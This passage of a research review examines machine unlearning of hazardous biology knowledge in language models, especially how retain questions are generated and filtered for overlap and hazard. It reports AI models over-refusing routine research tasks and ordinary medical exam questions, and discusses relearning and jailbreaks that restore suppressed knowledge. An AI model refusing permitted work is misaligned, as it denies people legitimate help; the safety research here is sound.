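The seven models, which also included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, are old, and newer ones may well do better. But Ko and colleagues used Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B, which are even older and smaller, so the gap between defining a concept and applying it is probably relevant to their results. Mancoridis and colleagues can't show whether unlearning widens this gap. A model might lose the ability to apply a concept but still define it correctly, and a test made only of definitions would miss the damage.

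There is some evidence that unlearning harms reasoning. *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested models that handle images as well as text, and every method that changed the weights reduced general reasoning on every part of the test. One method, which disturbs the model's activations while it reasons, often left it repeating words such as "wait". For text models, *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that methods such as negative preference optimization can damage a model's writing more than multiple-choice scores show, and it recommends adding tests of mathematics and instruction-following. Ko and colleagues' questions are better than multiple choice at revealing damage to writing, because the model has to write a whole answer, but they don't require it to reason.

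Comparison questions are also missing because each question can name only one term. This rule excludes harmless questions a student might ask, such as how cytomegalovirus differs from the virus that causes chickenpox, another herpesvirus. Answering requires the model to distinguish facts about the two viruses, and unlearning could make it confuse them even if it can still roughly define each one.

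Limiting questions to definition, usage and context may have a more serious drawback. Harmful answers often take the form of instructions, and a model that unlearns them may get worse at writing harmless instructions too. In *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models*, You, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for this damage in a model that handles images and text. Instead of terms, they extracted patterns from the harmful answers, such as a step-by-step layout or a phrase of the form "fill A with B", and had the model follow them on harmless topics. After RMU, the quality of the model's responses fell by more than 79%, while its scores on standard tests fell only modestly.

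The benchmark by You and colleagues has no definitional questions, so it doesn't show whether the model would have kept its definitions. It does show that unlearning can damage answers to questions that share the forget set's form, as well as those that share its vocabulary. A harmless question about how to repot a houseplant would test for damage related to form, but it asks for a procedure, so a model that keeps closely to Ko and colleagues' three kinds of question is unlikely to write many like it.

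## Filtering the questions for overlap and hazard

A model that writes questions may ignore part of its instructions, so Ko and colleagues filtered the questions before using them. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, judged whether each question was valid and whether a text in the forget set could help to answer it, but these checks did not cover whether the question was dangerous.

### The validity check and the overlap check

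For the validity check, GPT-4o mini receives only the question and replies "Valid" or "Invalid". A valid question has a clear meaning and requests information, with or without a question mark, but it doesn't have to be accurate. The question about thioredoxin reductase 2 and its doubtful abbreviation would pass, because a reader can tell what the writer wants to know.

To check for overlap, Ko and colleagues give GPT-4o mini a question and a text from the forget set. The model returns 1 if the text can support an answer and 0 if it can't. They drop a question if any text scores 1, however harmless the question is. In their example, the forget set defines COVID-19, and they rule out every question about that content "even in a benign context".

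Chen, Kang and colleagues (2024) developed this technique in *FASTTRACK* to find the training texts that support a given statement rather than merely resemble it. One test statement was that a company's network reached more than 100 million visitors a month. A search based on shared words also returned a text that put the figure at just over 95 million, which contradicts the statement. A language model that reads both can detect the difference.

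FASTTRACK is fairly accurate, but it misses some supporting texts and picks some that give no support. On two tests with 10,000 texts each, it found 69% and 98% of the supporting texts, and 81% and 88% of the texts it picked gave support. In one miss, GPT-4 failed to match the "President of the Executive Yuan" with the "Premier of Taiwan", who are the same official. Biology has many such pairs of names, such as human cytomegalovirus and human herpesvirus 5. Ko and colleagues report no accuracy figures for their own check, and GPT-4o mini is weaker than GPT-4.

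The filter drops a question if it matches any text in the forget set. Missing one match therefore often does no harm, because another text may still match, but a single false match removes a good question.

### How many questions survived

Ko and colleagues applied the filter to the questions about extracted terms and to those from the wider search, in which a trained model looked for failures further from the forget set:

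| Questions | Before filtering | After filtering | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| From harmful answers (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 200 | 161 | 80.5% |
| From biology papers (WMDP) | 1,000 | 105 | 10.5% |
| Wider search, LLMU | 1,837 | 1,640 | 89.3% |
| Wider search, GAKL | 1,938 | 1,678 | 86.6% |
| Wider search, NPOGD | 1,334 | 1,119 | 83.9% |
| Wider search, RMU | 1,627 | 359 | 22.1% |

The paper doesn't report how many questions each check removed. A model that writes questions in a fixed format should rarely produce an unclear one, so most of the removed questions probably failed the overlap check.

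They attribute the low biology yield to the harmless text in research papers, which is plausible, especially for definitions. A paper on cytomegalovirus usually defines the virus early on, while a harmful answer that mentions a pipe doesn't need to define one. The wider search also supports this explanation. Its questions didn't come directly from the papers, but the filter still removed far more of them for RMU, the only method with a biology forget set, than for the other methods.

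But part of the gap is simple arithmetic. Because one match is enough to drop a question, a larger forget set removes more questions even if its texts are no more informative. Suppose each of n texts has the same small chance p of matching a question, independently of the others. Then

$$P(\text{question kept}) = (1-p)^n$$

With 50 harmful answers, a yield of 80.5% corresponds to a p of about 0.4%. With 200 texts and the same p, the yield would fall to 42%. The actual biology yield of 10.5% corresponds to a p of about 1.1%. On this rough model, a biology paper was between two and three times as likely as a harmful answer to match a given question, and the larger number of texts explains the rest of the difference in yield. The texts aren't independent, since each question comes from one of them, but the calculation shows how strict the rule is. If GPT-4o mini wrongly reported support in one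 comparison out of 90, those errors alone would remove nearly nine in ten biology questions.

These figures assume that Ko and colleagues compared the biology questions with the 200 papers they had sampled, which they describe as the forget set. But Li and colleagues drew RMU's training texts from the full corpus of more than 24,000 papers, so a question that none of the 200 papers answers may well be answered by another paper in the corpus. Such a question would not be a knowledge hole under Ko and colleagues' fourth condition, so some of the 105 remaining questions may not belong in the test. Checking them against the full corpus would show which ones belong, but with a match rate near 1.1%, hardly any would remain.

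### What the overlap check costs

Dropping every question that the forget set answers works well for harmful answers, because the developer wants the model to lose everything in them. It works much less well for research papers. Nobody wants a model to forget what COVID-19 is, but if a paper in the forget set explains it, the overlap check drops any question that the explanation answers. The test then can't detect whether the model has lost this knowledge, though ordinary users would notice very quickly.

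The check may be a bigger problem if the questions are for a retain set, because it removes the harmless questions closest to the forget set, where unlearning does the most damage. The remaining questions are more likely to be about terms that the papers mention without explaining. A retain set made from those 105 questions would therefore do little to protect the common vocabulary that the papers explain.

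There is still a reason to drop the closest questions. If the forget set explains COVID-19 and the retain set has a question about it, the two terms of the loss push the model in opposite directions on the same fact. Ko and colleagues report no results for the questions they dropped, so we can't tell whether this conflict would do more harm than the gap in protection left by dropping them.

Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) resolve this conflict in the opposite way in *From Chaos to Clarity*. Their system, LUCID, generates questions that test whether a model has forgotten the forget set. It leaves out any fact that the retain set also contains, because the model is allowed to retain it.

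LUCID first has a model extract facts from both sets of text. Each fact is a triple that links two things by a relation, such as (Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts School), and the triples from each set together form a knowledge graph. LUCID then deletes from the forget graph every triple that also occurs in the retain graph. If F and R are the two sets of triples, the facts left to test are

$$F \setminus (F \cap R)$$

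A language model then writes roughly four questions for each remaining fact. When Jiang and colleagues ran LUCID on two collections of texts, it deleted 31.7% of the facts in the forget graphs for news articles and 33.7% for books. On the news articles, this cut the number of test questions by 45% and the number of apparent failures to forget, counted by matching words, by more than 70%. So most of the apparent failures concerned facts that the models were supposed to keep.

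If a retain set of general biology explained COVID-19, LUCID would treat the explanation as knowledge to keep, even if a forget paper also contained it. Ko and colleagues' check can't do this because it uses only the forget set. However, Jiang and colleagues haven't tried LUCID on biology. LUCID also depends on fairly unreliable extraction. In a sample they checked by hand, they judged only 76% of the news facts and 61% of the book facts accurate. They also describe exact matching as an approximation, since identical triples can mean different things in different contexts. Exact matching would also miss many shared facts in biology, where two papers may use different names for the same virus.

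### Why overlap and hazard are different

A question overlaps with the forget set if one of its texts helps to answer it. A question is hazardous if the question itself, or a good answer to it, conveys dangerous detail. Neither property implies the other:

| | A forget-set text helps to answer it | No forget-set text helps to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "What is COVID-19?", if a paper explains it: dropped | "What do pipes do in plumbing?": kept |
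| Hazardous | A request for a dangerous procedure that a text describes: dropped | A request for a dangerous procedure that no text describes: kept |

An overlap check removes a hazardous question only if the forget set contains its answer. Fifty harmful answers cover very few of the dangerous things people could ask about, and 200 papers cover only a small part of hazardous biology. LUCID can also miss hazards, because it would count a dangerous fact as knowledge to keep if both sets of text contained it.

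Ko and colleagues write that their filter removes questions that "overlap with harmful knowledge", but they instruct GPT-4o mini to check only whether the text can support an answer. Their harm score rates a model's replies to harmful requests, not the questions themselves. For the questions about extracted terms, safety in the published procedure depends on the instructions given to the question writer.

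That may be enough for most of these questions, since asking for a definition is rarely dangerous. But the groups that GPT-4o mini found among the filtered questions include explosives and military applications, as well as toxicology and pathogen inactivation. Questions in these groups can be harmless, but a careful developer would want someone to read them.

The wider search has less protection against hazardous questions. Ko and colleagues rewarded the searching model for valid, varied questions that the unlearned model answered badly, and nothing in the reward discouraged hazardous ones. Since an unlearned model is supposed to answer hazardous questions badly, the reward could steer the search towards the topics the developer wanted to remove. The overlap check would catch only the questions that the forget set helps to answer. Ko and colleagues don't report that the search drifted towards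 those topics, and the examples they print are mostly mundane, such as how to catch a butterfly, but one is about the proper procedure for disposing of dangerous chemicals, so the search wasn't limited to definitions.

### Where detail can escape

Detail from a source text can remain in the question, in the answer, in the terms taken together, or in the text the model writes before the questions.

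A question can contain hazardous detail even if its answer doesn't. Suppose the source text is a bread recipe and the question is "Who first identified the yeast that bakers leave in dough overnight at 4°C?" The answer isn't in the recipe, so the question passes the overlap check even though it reveals a temperature and a duration.

Ko and colleagues do not describe checking the answers for danger. They had a model rate the answers for quality, but its instructions included depth and level of detail among the criteria. A high score is therefore no evidence that an answer is safe, and the more specific of two answers may even score higher.

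Ko and colleagues run both checks on one question at a time, so questions that are harmless individually can pass even if together they list the main ingredients of something dangerous. Only a reviewer who sees the questions grouped by source text would notice the problem.

The intermediate output is the most direct route to harmful content, because it includes the model's restatement of the harmful answer. The restatement is left out of the finished dataset but stays in logs and saved outputs until someone deletes it. PKU-SafeRLHF is already public, so restating its samples reveals little new. Restating texts from a restricted corpus would be riskier.

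The biology instruction doesn't require a restatement, but the overlap check still sends each paper to GPT-4o mini, which runs on OpenAI's servers. A developer who has promised SecureBio not to share the corpus would need to find out whether this counts as sharing.

### Using models as moderators

Researchers who study over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests, have a similar filtering problem because they need prompts that look dangerous but aren't. For *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) made 80,000 such prompts by having a model rewrite harmful prompts into safe ones. Some of the rewritten prompts were still harmful, so they added a hazard check.

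Three models (GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) read each prompt, explained their reasoning and voted on whether it was safe. A prompt needed a majority to pass. The models let through 16% of the toxic prompts, while human experts (researchers who knew the guidelines well) let through 8%. The models wrongly rejected 4% of the safe prompts, and the experts 5.3%.

How many harmful prompts remain depends on how many there were at the start. If t is the share of toxic prompts before moderation, the share afterwards is

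$$\frac{0.16\,t}{0.16\,t+0.96\,(1-t)}$$

Cui and colleagues assume that at most 10% of the prompts were toxic before moderation, which would leave at most 1.8% toxic afterward, or roughly 1,400 of the 80,000. If 30% had been toxic at first, nearly 7% of the remaining prompts would be toxic. General questions about extracted terms should start with a much lower share, so the same moderators would leave very few hazardous ones. Because the share left depends on the starting share, strict instructions for the question writer are still useful when a hazard check follows.

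Cui and colleagues also rechecked rejected prompts, since moderators can wrongly reject a prompt because of particular words. Mistral 7B, a small model with no safety moderation, answered each rejected prompt, and the prompt went into the dataset if the moderators judged the answer safe. Checking answers is better than checking questions alone, but a safe answer from a small model is weak evidence that the question is safe, because a more knowledgeable model might give much more detail. For a retain set, the moderators would have to check the answers that the developer trains on.

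The models used as moderators in 2024 are now old, and the prompts in OR-Bench concern subjects such as violence, hate and privacy. Recognising a dangerous detail in virology requires different knowledge. Cui and colleagues also tried ordinary human workers as moderators, but the workers did worse than the models, apparently because they lacked the knowledge to judge the prompts.

### How well models recognise hazardous science

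Recent results vary widely with the type of material. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) trained a small classifier, BioSafe-Guard, to catch hazardous requests about protein design. It caught 624 of 631 and wrongly blocked 3 of 300 harmless ones. The seven it missed involved proteins that a database lists as toxins but that scientists routinely study for medicine, agriculture or biochemistry. The paper concludes that any classifier that reads only the prompt will struggle with such cases and suggests assessing the model's output as well. Ko and colleagues' preference for boundary terms would produce more questions of this kind.

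General-purpose models did very badly in *BioFirewall* (2026), which tested five of them on 100 biological sequences that stood in for toxins and 100 harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-next-80b caught only 1% to 5% of the toxin stand-ins, while a specialised classifier caught 63% with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. The same models wouldn't necessarily do this badly on hazardous questions, because a long string of letters is much harder for a language model to interpret than an English sentence. General questions shouldn't contain sequences, but research papers sometimes do, and a general-purpose model is evidently a poor choice for catching one that ends up in an answer.

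*FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, compared a model judge's harm scores with those of three human experts. The judge ranked the items in a broadly similar order to the experts, with a rank correlation of 0.627 (1 is an identical order). But it scored them 18.4 points higher on a scale of 0 to 100, although the gap narrowed for the most harmful content. The experts' own average scores ranged from 36.3 to 46.1. A fixed cut-off would therefore give different results depending on who did the scoring. A judge like this is better suited to deciding which questions an expert should read first than to approving questions on its own.

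Filtering out the questions that a model refuses could remove many of the best ones and still leave hazardous ones behind. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested AI agents on routine research tasks and on tasks that concealed a biosecurity risk, and nearly every configuration refused the routine tasks more often. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 refused some ordinary medical exam questions on anatomy, physiology and pharmacology, which are very close to the general questions that Ko and colleagues wanted.

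Keyword filters have a different weakness, as their results depend mainly on how strict someone makes them. *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (2025) drew on guidance from bodies such as the World Health Organization to build filters at three levels of strictness, and applied them to CORD-19, a collection of papers on coronaviruses. The mildest removed 0.46% of the records, the middle one 20.87% and the strictest 70.40%. Keyword filters would be especially likely to remove questions made from hazardous texts, because these questions contain terms from those texts by design.

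### Deciding what counts as hazardous

A reviewer, human or model, needs a more precise standard than the words "safe" and "general" in Ko and colleagues' instructions.

*RefusalBench* (2026) uses five criteria to select biology prompts that every model should refuse. The prompt must come from a high-risk source, explicitly aim to make something more harmful, and request a procedure or other actionable output. It must also have no defensive or medical framing, and be specific enough for independent reviewers to agree that refusal is right. A question asking for the definition of a virus fails several of these criteria. But the criteria pick out only the plainest cases. A question could be unsuitable for a retain set without meeting all five, because one with a medical framing, for example, might still draw out a dangerous procedure.

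Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, offer a standard that fits general questions better. Writing for SecureBio, they sort biology into three sets and recommend who should have access to each:

| Set | Content | Recommended access |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | A very narrow range of the most dangerous topics | Exclude from training data and refuse to general users |
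| Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) | Detailed research knowledge with notable potential for misuse | Verified researchers only |
| Related Biology | Harmless biology, including harmless questions close to the boundary | Everyone |

They describe the questions close to the boundary as asking for "benign, high-level or commonly known information about risky topics", which closely matches what Ko and colleagues were trying to produce. A reviewer can apply this description to an answer as easily as to a question. An encyclopedia-level explanation of a virus would belong in the third set, but an answer to the same question that goes into detailed laboratory methods might belong in the second.

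The boundary remains unclear in places, and Marshall and colleagues draw it as a gradient. To deal with this, they had 15 specialists with doctorates write all 542 prompts by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of expert review and needed a consensus to be included. Some prompts name no organism, so that a model can't recognise danger just by looking for pathogen names.

### Review by experts and lawyers

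Li and colleagues had people check the WMDP questions for hazards. Specialists flagged any question they considered sensitive by their own models of risk, and Li and colleagues immediately excluded it. Because most of the concerns involved biology and chemistry, two more specialists checked each question in those subjects for sensitive information. Finally, outside lawyers helped assess whether publication would comply with US export controls, which cover some technical information about weapons and dual-use technology as well as physical goods.

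This process has advantages over a model moderator. Specialists can recognise a detail that matters in the laboratory, and two of them can catch each other's mistakes. They also saw the answers, because the questions were multiple-choice. The lawyers addressed a risk that both specialists and models are likely to miss, since a fact can be legally restricted even if it seems scientifically unremarkable.

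But Li and colleagues don't report how often the specialists agreed, or what standard they shared beyond their own judgement. Reviewing each question separately also misses terms that are revealing only as a group.

After the review, Li and colleagues withheld 122 biosecurity questions, nearly 9% of the total before removal, even though specialists had written them for publication. WMDP deliberately tests knowledge close to real hazards, so the share among general questions should be much lower. Still, the result shows that even experts trying to avoid sensitive material can include some by accident, and a language model following a one-paragraph instruction could do the same.

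The usual reason for using models instead of specialists is cost. WMDP's 3,668 questions cost more than $200,000, or about $55 each, including the writing. Ko and colleagues were left with 266 questions about extracted terms across both datasets. At the same rate, having specialists review all of them would cost about $15,000. The actual cost would probably be lower because the questions are already written, although full answers take longer to read than multiple-choice options. The wider search produced thousands of questions, so it would be more practical there for models to choose which ones the specialists read.

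## Other ways to produce harmless data near the forget set

Ko and colleagues keep a word from the hazardous text and discard the rest. Other researchers keep the form of a question, the wording of a whole exchange, or only the subject, and some never show a model the hazardous text. What they keep determines which harmless knowledge the data can protect and how much hazardous detail it can contain.

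### Keeping the form of a question

In *RULE*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) teach a model to refuse questions about a chosen person, such as the novelist Stephen King. After the first stage of training, the model refuses too many questions, including similar ones about other people. To correct this, they have GPT-4o mini rewrite each question about King as one about another famous person, such as J.K. Rowling, and answer it. The new question must keep the original's style, sentence structure and length, and any events in it must be real.

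The swapped questions are then used for reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers. Half the reward is for not refusing, and half is for sharing enough wording with a reference answer. The reference answer comes from the original model, so it is unclear what happens to the answers that GPT-4o mini supplied.

Swapping names works well when the forget set is about people, because the rest of the question is usually harmless. For example, "Where was he born?" is harmless unless it is about the person to be forgotten. With hazardous knowledge, the danger often lies in what the question asks for. If a forget set covered sourdough and a model replaced "sourdough" with "brioche", the new question would still ask for a baking method, and much of the answer would also apply to sourdough. RULE's method has no step to catch this. Zhang and colleagues did not need one because they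 were removing knowledge about celebrities and the Harry Potter books.

The swapped questions cover two kinds of closeness, a shared form and a loosely related subject. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) separates these by sorting the data around a forget set into direct, indirect and syntactic neighbours. Direct neighbours are closely connected to the target. Indirect neighbours share something with it, such as a profession, but have no direct link. For the Italian historian Benedetto Varchi, they include Leonardo Bruni and Petrarch, who died more than a century before Varchi was born. Syntactic neighbours share only sentence structure, and earlier work had found that performance drops most on these when the forget set consists of questions and answers.

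Sentence structure is fairly easy to measure. A model first replaces names, dates and organisations with placeholders, so that "When was Stephen King born?" and "When was Marie Curie born?" become identical. The similarity of two masked questions s₁ and s₂ is then

$$1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

where d is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other, and the bars give each string's length. A developer can count two questions as similar at 0.75 or above and as different at 0.4 or below. Filling the masked questions with names from outside the forget set produces new questions with the same structure. It then makes sense to keep only those that the original model answers correctly.

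With this technique, only the masking model needs access to the forget questions, and the person or model that fills in the blanks gets a template. But masking removes names and dates and leaves verbs and methods in place, so a template made from a hazardous question could still show what someone wanted to do.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that fine-tuning an unlearned model on harmless data consistently brought back forgotten content when the data had a similar sentence structure to the forget set, even if the two had no topic in common. A retain set works differently, because the forget term counteracts the same knowledge during the same run, but the result is still a reason not to train further on such data after unlearning. The paper proposes paraphrasing the forget set into varied forms before unlearning, so that forgetting depends less on one phrasing.

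### Rewriting a harmful exchange

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, kept much more of the source. They took prompts and answers about animal abuse from BeaverTails, a collection of chatbot exchanges with safety labels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each full exchange and wrote a harmless version that kept as much of the wording, structure and style as possible. It had to preserve the number of sentences and the hedging, and to prefer substitutes that sounded like the words they replaced. The rewritten prompts include "What are some ways to nurture a small animal?" and a question about how to bathe an animal.

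This produced a harmless counterpart for each of the 371 exchanges in the forget set, plus 128 more for measuring damage. A model that trains on both exchanges in a pair can't succeed by avoiding a topic or a style, because almost everything except the harmful idea is the same.

The approach makes it hard for the rewritten text to be true or sensible. In one rewritten exchange about heating soup slowly, the answer is that herbs can't release their full taste as the temperature rises gradually. The sentence has the right structure, but few cooks would agree with it. Ordinary training on such answers would teach the model their mistakes.

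Leakage depends heavily on the subject. Sondej and colleagues chose animal abuse because it requires no specialist knowledge, so a reader who guessed the original from its rhyme would learn nothing useful. But if the original were a laboratory protocol, a rewriter told to change only what is necessary might replace a dangerous organism with a harmless relative and leave the temperatures, quantities and order of steps intact. Sondej and colleagues describe no check of the rewrites, and their method has no step that would reliably catch such a leak.

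They did not use it on hazardous biology. For WMDP, their retain set was 1,000 ordinary web documents from FineFineWeb, which sorts web pages by subject. They used biology pages for biosecurity and computing pages for cybersecurity. Even for animal abuse, the safe exchanges already in BeaverTails performed "similarly well", so it is doubtful that the close rewriting was worth the effort.

Sondej and colleagues matched the forget and retain sets even more closely when they removed sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and endorsing whatever they believe. Their source had a sycophantic answer and an impartial answer to every prompt. They put the sycophantic answers in the forget set and the impartial ones in the retain set, so both sets had the same prompts. This works well for isolating a habit. It is much less useful for hazardous knowledge, because the harmless answer to a hazardous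 request is usually a refusal, and training on refusals does nothing to preserve harmless knowledge such as the definition of cytomegalovirus.

### Grading questions by distance

The methods described so far produce harmless data at roughly one distance from the source. SUITE, a training and testing dataset by Peleg and colleagues, covers a range of distances. Its four topics to forget are the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Each topic consists of 25 facts, so the boundary between what to forget and what to keep is unusually clear.

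The retain questions for each topic fall into 16 levels. For the Challenger disaster, the closest level has questions about the space shuttle, such as the year of its first flight. More distant levels cover the shuttle Columbia and its disaster, then other accidents and space missions. Gemini 3 Pro generated the levels, and Peleg and colleagues checked them by hand. Half the questions from the eleven closest levels are for training. The five most distant levels are only for testing, to show whether protection extends beyond the subjects in the retain set.

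Three further groups cover other kinds of closeness:

- Some questions share the form of a forget question, such as how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres.
- Others share only a word, such as the depth of the Challenger Deep, a place in the ocean.
- The last group is general knowledge, such as the year of Julius Caesar's assassination.

The questions that share a word with the forget set revealed an odd failure, though they look trivial. Peleg and colleagues asked which letter in "Challenger" is the first to appear a second time, and the original model correctly answered L. After unlearning with an older dataset in which "Challenger" appeared only in the forget set, the model gave a wrong answer or gibberish with five of the six methods they tried.

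These questions are the most similar to the ones that Ko and colleagues make from everyday terms. A question about pipes in plumbing and a question about the Challenger Deep both keep a word but use it in an unrelated subject. Many biology terms can't be reused this way. "Cytomegalovirus", for example, has no second meaning, so a question about it stays close to the forget set in both subject and wording, like the closest levels in SUITE.

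SUITE would be harder to apply to hazardous knowledge because, although its generating model doesn't need a source document, someone has to write down the facts to be forgotten. That list is harmless when the topic is a space shuttle, but for a weapon it would be among the most dangerous documents in the project. A developer could write the questions at the distant levels from the topic's name alone, but would need the facts, or an expert who knows them, to check that the closest questions were on the right side of the boundary between what to forget and what to keep.

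### Starting from a subject or a rule

A developer can also start with harmless data and select what is closest to the forget set. For each person to be forgotten, *Opt-Out* (2024) selected ten others whose Wikipedia pages linked to that person's page and were linked from it, favouring the pages with the most views. The links identify people connected to the target, and the preference for views favours famous people, whom a model probably knows best and is least likely to forget.

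The general biology papers that Li and colleagues compiled for WMDP are a broader version of the same idea. They excluded hazardous papers by keyword, so no model had to read one, but a dangerous paper that didn't use the keywords could get through. The web pages that Sondej and colleagues used carry a similar risk, since a page's subject label doesn't indicate how dangerous the page is. Both sets of text are close to the forget set in subject, but they contain the contested terms only by chance.

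Anthropic generated data from written rules for its Constitutional Classifiers, filters announced in 2025 that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The rules, called a constitution, describe categories of content to block and categories to allow, such as recipes for mustard. Claude, Anthropic's model, writes many prompts and answers in each category, which are then translated and reworded for variety.

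The harmless half of that process could supply retain questions without anyone showing the model a hazardous document. A reviewer can easily check the list of categories before a model writes anything, and whoever writes the categories can choose how close each one is to the boundary. But the text draws on whatever the generating model learned in training, so a capable model writing about a sensitive category could add detail that no source document contained. The categories also don't show which words the forget set uses, and unlearning can damage the model's use of a word that nobody listed.

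The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Hazardous text the generating model reads | What could leak | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, by Ko and colleagues | One whole text at a time | Details in questions, answers or intermediate output | Word, often subject |
| Swapped names in RULE, by Zhang and colleagues | One question at a time | A dangerous request with a new name in it | Structure, some subject |
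| Masked templates | Questions, but only during masking | Verbs and methods left in the template | Structure |
| Rewritten exchanges, by Sondej and colleagues | A whole prompt and answer | Steps and quantities that the rewrite leaves alone | Structure and words |
| SUITE, by Peleg and colleagues | No document, though someone must list the facts to forget | Facts from that list, in the closest questions | Meaning in graded steps, structure, word |
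| General biology papers, by Li and colleagues | None | Dangerous papers that avoid the keywords | Subject |
| Constitutional Classifiers | None for the harmless half | Detail the model already knows | Subject, some words |

No method in the table is best on every count. Those that use most of the hazardous text can produce data closest to it, while those that use none are safer but may miss the vocabulary that unlearning puts at risk. Closeness seems to matter, at least for facts about people and other entities. When *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) replaced its own set of neighbours with Wikipedia data, scores on neighbouring knowledge fell by one to two points out of 100.

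### Unlearning without a retain set

Hu and colleagues would rather not collect harmless data at all. They point out that an ideal retain set is often unavailable, and that any retain set biases the model towards its own subject matter. Their alternative, SHRED, searches the forget texts for harmless material.

SHRED relies on the fact that most words in a text are predictable. In an invented sentence such as "The author was born in Lisbon in 1956", "born in" is easy to guess from the preceding words, while "Lisbon" and "1956", which carry the information, are much harder. SHRED uses the original model to compute the probability of every word in each forget text. It marks the least probable fraction for forgetting and treats the remaining words as an anchor. It leaves out the opening words, which are hard to predict only because the model has so little context.

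The new model, with weights θ′, then learns to match a target distribution q_t at each position t:

$$\sum_{x\in D_f}\;\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(q_t\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)$$

At the anchor positions, q_t is the original model's prediction. At the positions marked for forgetting, it is the same prediction with the memorised word removed and the other probabilities scaled up. A stricter version also removes the most likely alternatives, to make the fact harder to recover with a paraphrase. To save memory, SHRED compares only the most probable words at each position.

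Hu and colleagues tested SHRED on four main benchmarks, which cover invented authors, news and books, famous people, and facts they had trained into a model. SHRED sometimes preserved general knowledge very well. On one benchmark, MMLU accuracy was 51.2% after unlearning, compared with 50.1% before. It preserved knowledge closer to the forget set less well. Scores on questions about the retain set fell from 0.552 to 0.389 for news and from 0.669 to 0.519 for books.

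Those losses don't show that a retain set would have helped. On the books, the best score for any method that used one was 0.512, and that method forgot less. The retain data may have been poor, or the other methods may have used it poorly.

Hazardous biology is a harder case for SHRED, and none of the four benchmarks covers it. The least probable words in a research paper are likely to be technical terms, including harmless ones. SHRED would therefore tend to mark for forgetting the same words that Ko and colleagues extract to protect. SHRED's anchor is made of ordinary language, which is not what RMU damaged most.

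Sondej and colleagues also designed a method that does some of what a retain set would otherwise do. They found that the strongest patterns in a model's activations on WMDP's biology facts represented broad concepts such as "virus" and "RNA", and even common words such as "the". Patterns specific to the hazardous material were weaker. Their method suppresses the strong patterns in each weight update, so that the update mostly changes the weak ones. The version they tested needs no retain set to find the strong patterns, but the version they now recommend finds them from retain text, so the choice of that text matters again.

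They also made the forget set smaller. Instead of research papers, they used three short sentences for each hazardous fact, and told GPT-4.1 to add nothing unnecessary. They report that leaving out the extra text "greatly reduces disruption". This addresses one problem with WMDP's biology papers, which is that the model also learns to forget the harmless background in them. With a smaller forget set, less nearby knowledge needs protecting, but writing one means stating each hazardous fact plainly, so the file is more dangerous than the papers it replaces.

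### Specifying only what to keep

Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, turn the problem around. Nobody can list every harmful request, so they specify only what the model should keep and try to remove everything else. Their loss is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[\log p_\theta(x)]\;+\;(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}[-\log p_\theta(x)]$$

The first term lowers the probability of text that the model itself generates, which is used in place of the forget set. This pushes the model's predictions towards a uniform distribution, in which every next word is equally likely. The second term is ordinary training on the retain set. When a prompt leads to predictions close enough to uniform, the system returns a fixed refusal instead of gibberish.

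With 52,000 medical instructions as the retain set, the method reduced the success rate of jailbreaks for general harmful requests on the largest model, OLMo-2-7B, from between 27% and 29% to less than 1%. Average accuracy on medical exams fell only from 50.6% to 47.5%, but the model lost nearly all its other abilities. Its accuracy on a test of school mathematics fell from 71.3% to 0.4%, and its accuracy on MMLU fell to 23.1%, slightly below random guessing.

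That drawback may be acceptable for a hospital's assistant, which does not need to solve algebra problems. Sasaki and colleagues recommend the method only for such specialised models. They also found that fine-tuning on 400 general instructions raised the success rate of harmful requests to about 40%, so the model had suppressed the knowledge rather than lost it.

Hazardous biology would be hard to remove even from a specialised model. Sasaki and colleagues found that their medical model could still answer some unrelated prompts, many of them about health or biology, because it represented them much as it did the medical ones. It could no longer answer the harmful requests in their tests, which were far from medicine. Questions about dangerous viruses are close to medicine, so a model that keeps medical knowledge would probably keep some of the answers. A developer would then have to decide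 again which parts of virology to protect.

### Where forgetting should stop

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, argue that a forget set by itself is "often insufficient to specify what knowledge should be removed". A hazardous sentence can appear in another language or in different words, and a developer wants all those versions gone. They call this wider target the unlearning scope. For a text x and a task T, it is the set of all texts that express the same knowledge:

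$$[x]_T=\{\tilde{x} : x\sim_T\tilde{x}\}$$

The definition is clear, but the difficulty lies in deciding when the relation ∼, "expresses the same knowledge for this task", holds. The definition also allows no degrees of equivalence. If text A is equivalent to B, and B to C, then A must be equivalent to C. A chain of small changes could lead from a dangerous protocol to a schoolbook paragraph, and the definition gives no indication of where equivalence ends. Marshall and colleagues' gradient seems closer to how biology works.

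Liao and colleagues have DeepSeek's reasoning model read each item in the forget set, explain why it falls within the scope, and write a polite refusal. The model being unlearned trains on these explanations and refusals, together with gradient ascent and a normal retain term. On WMDP's biology questions, it scored 7.01 out of 10 for forgetting and 4.19 for retention. Training on the refusals without the explanations raised forgetting to 8.99 but cut retention to 2.87, because the model learned to refuse without learning when it should.

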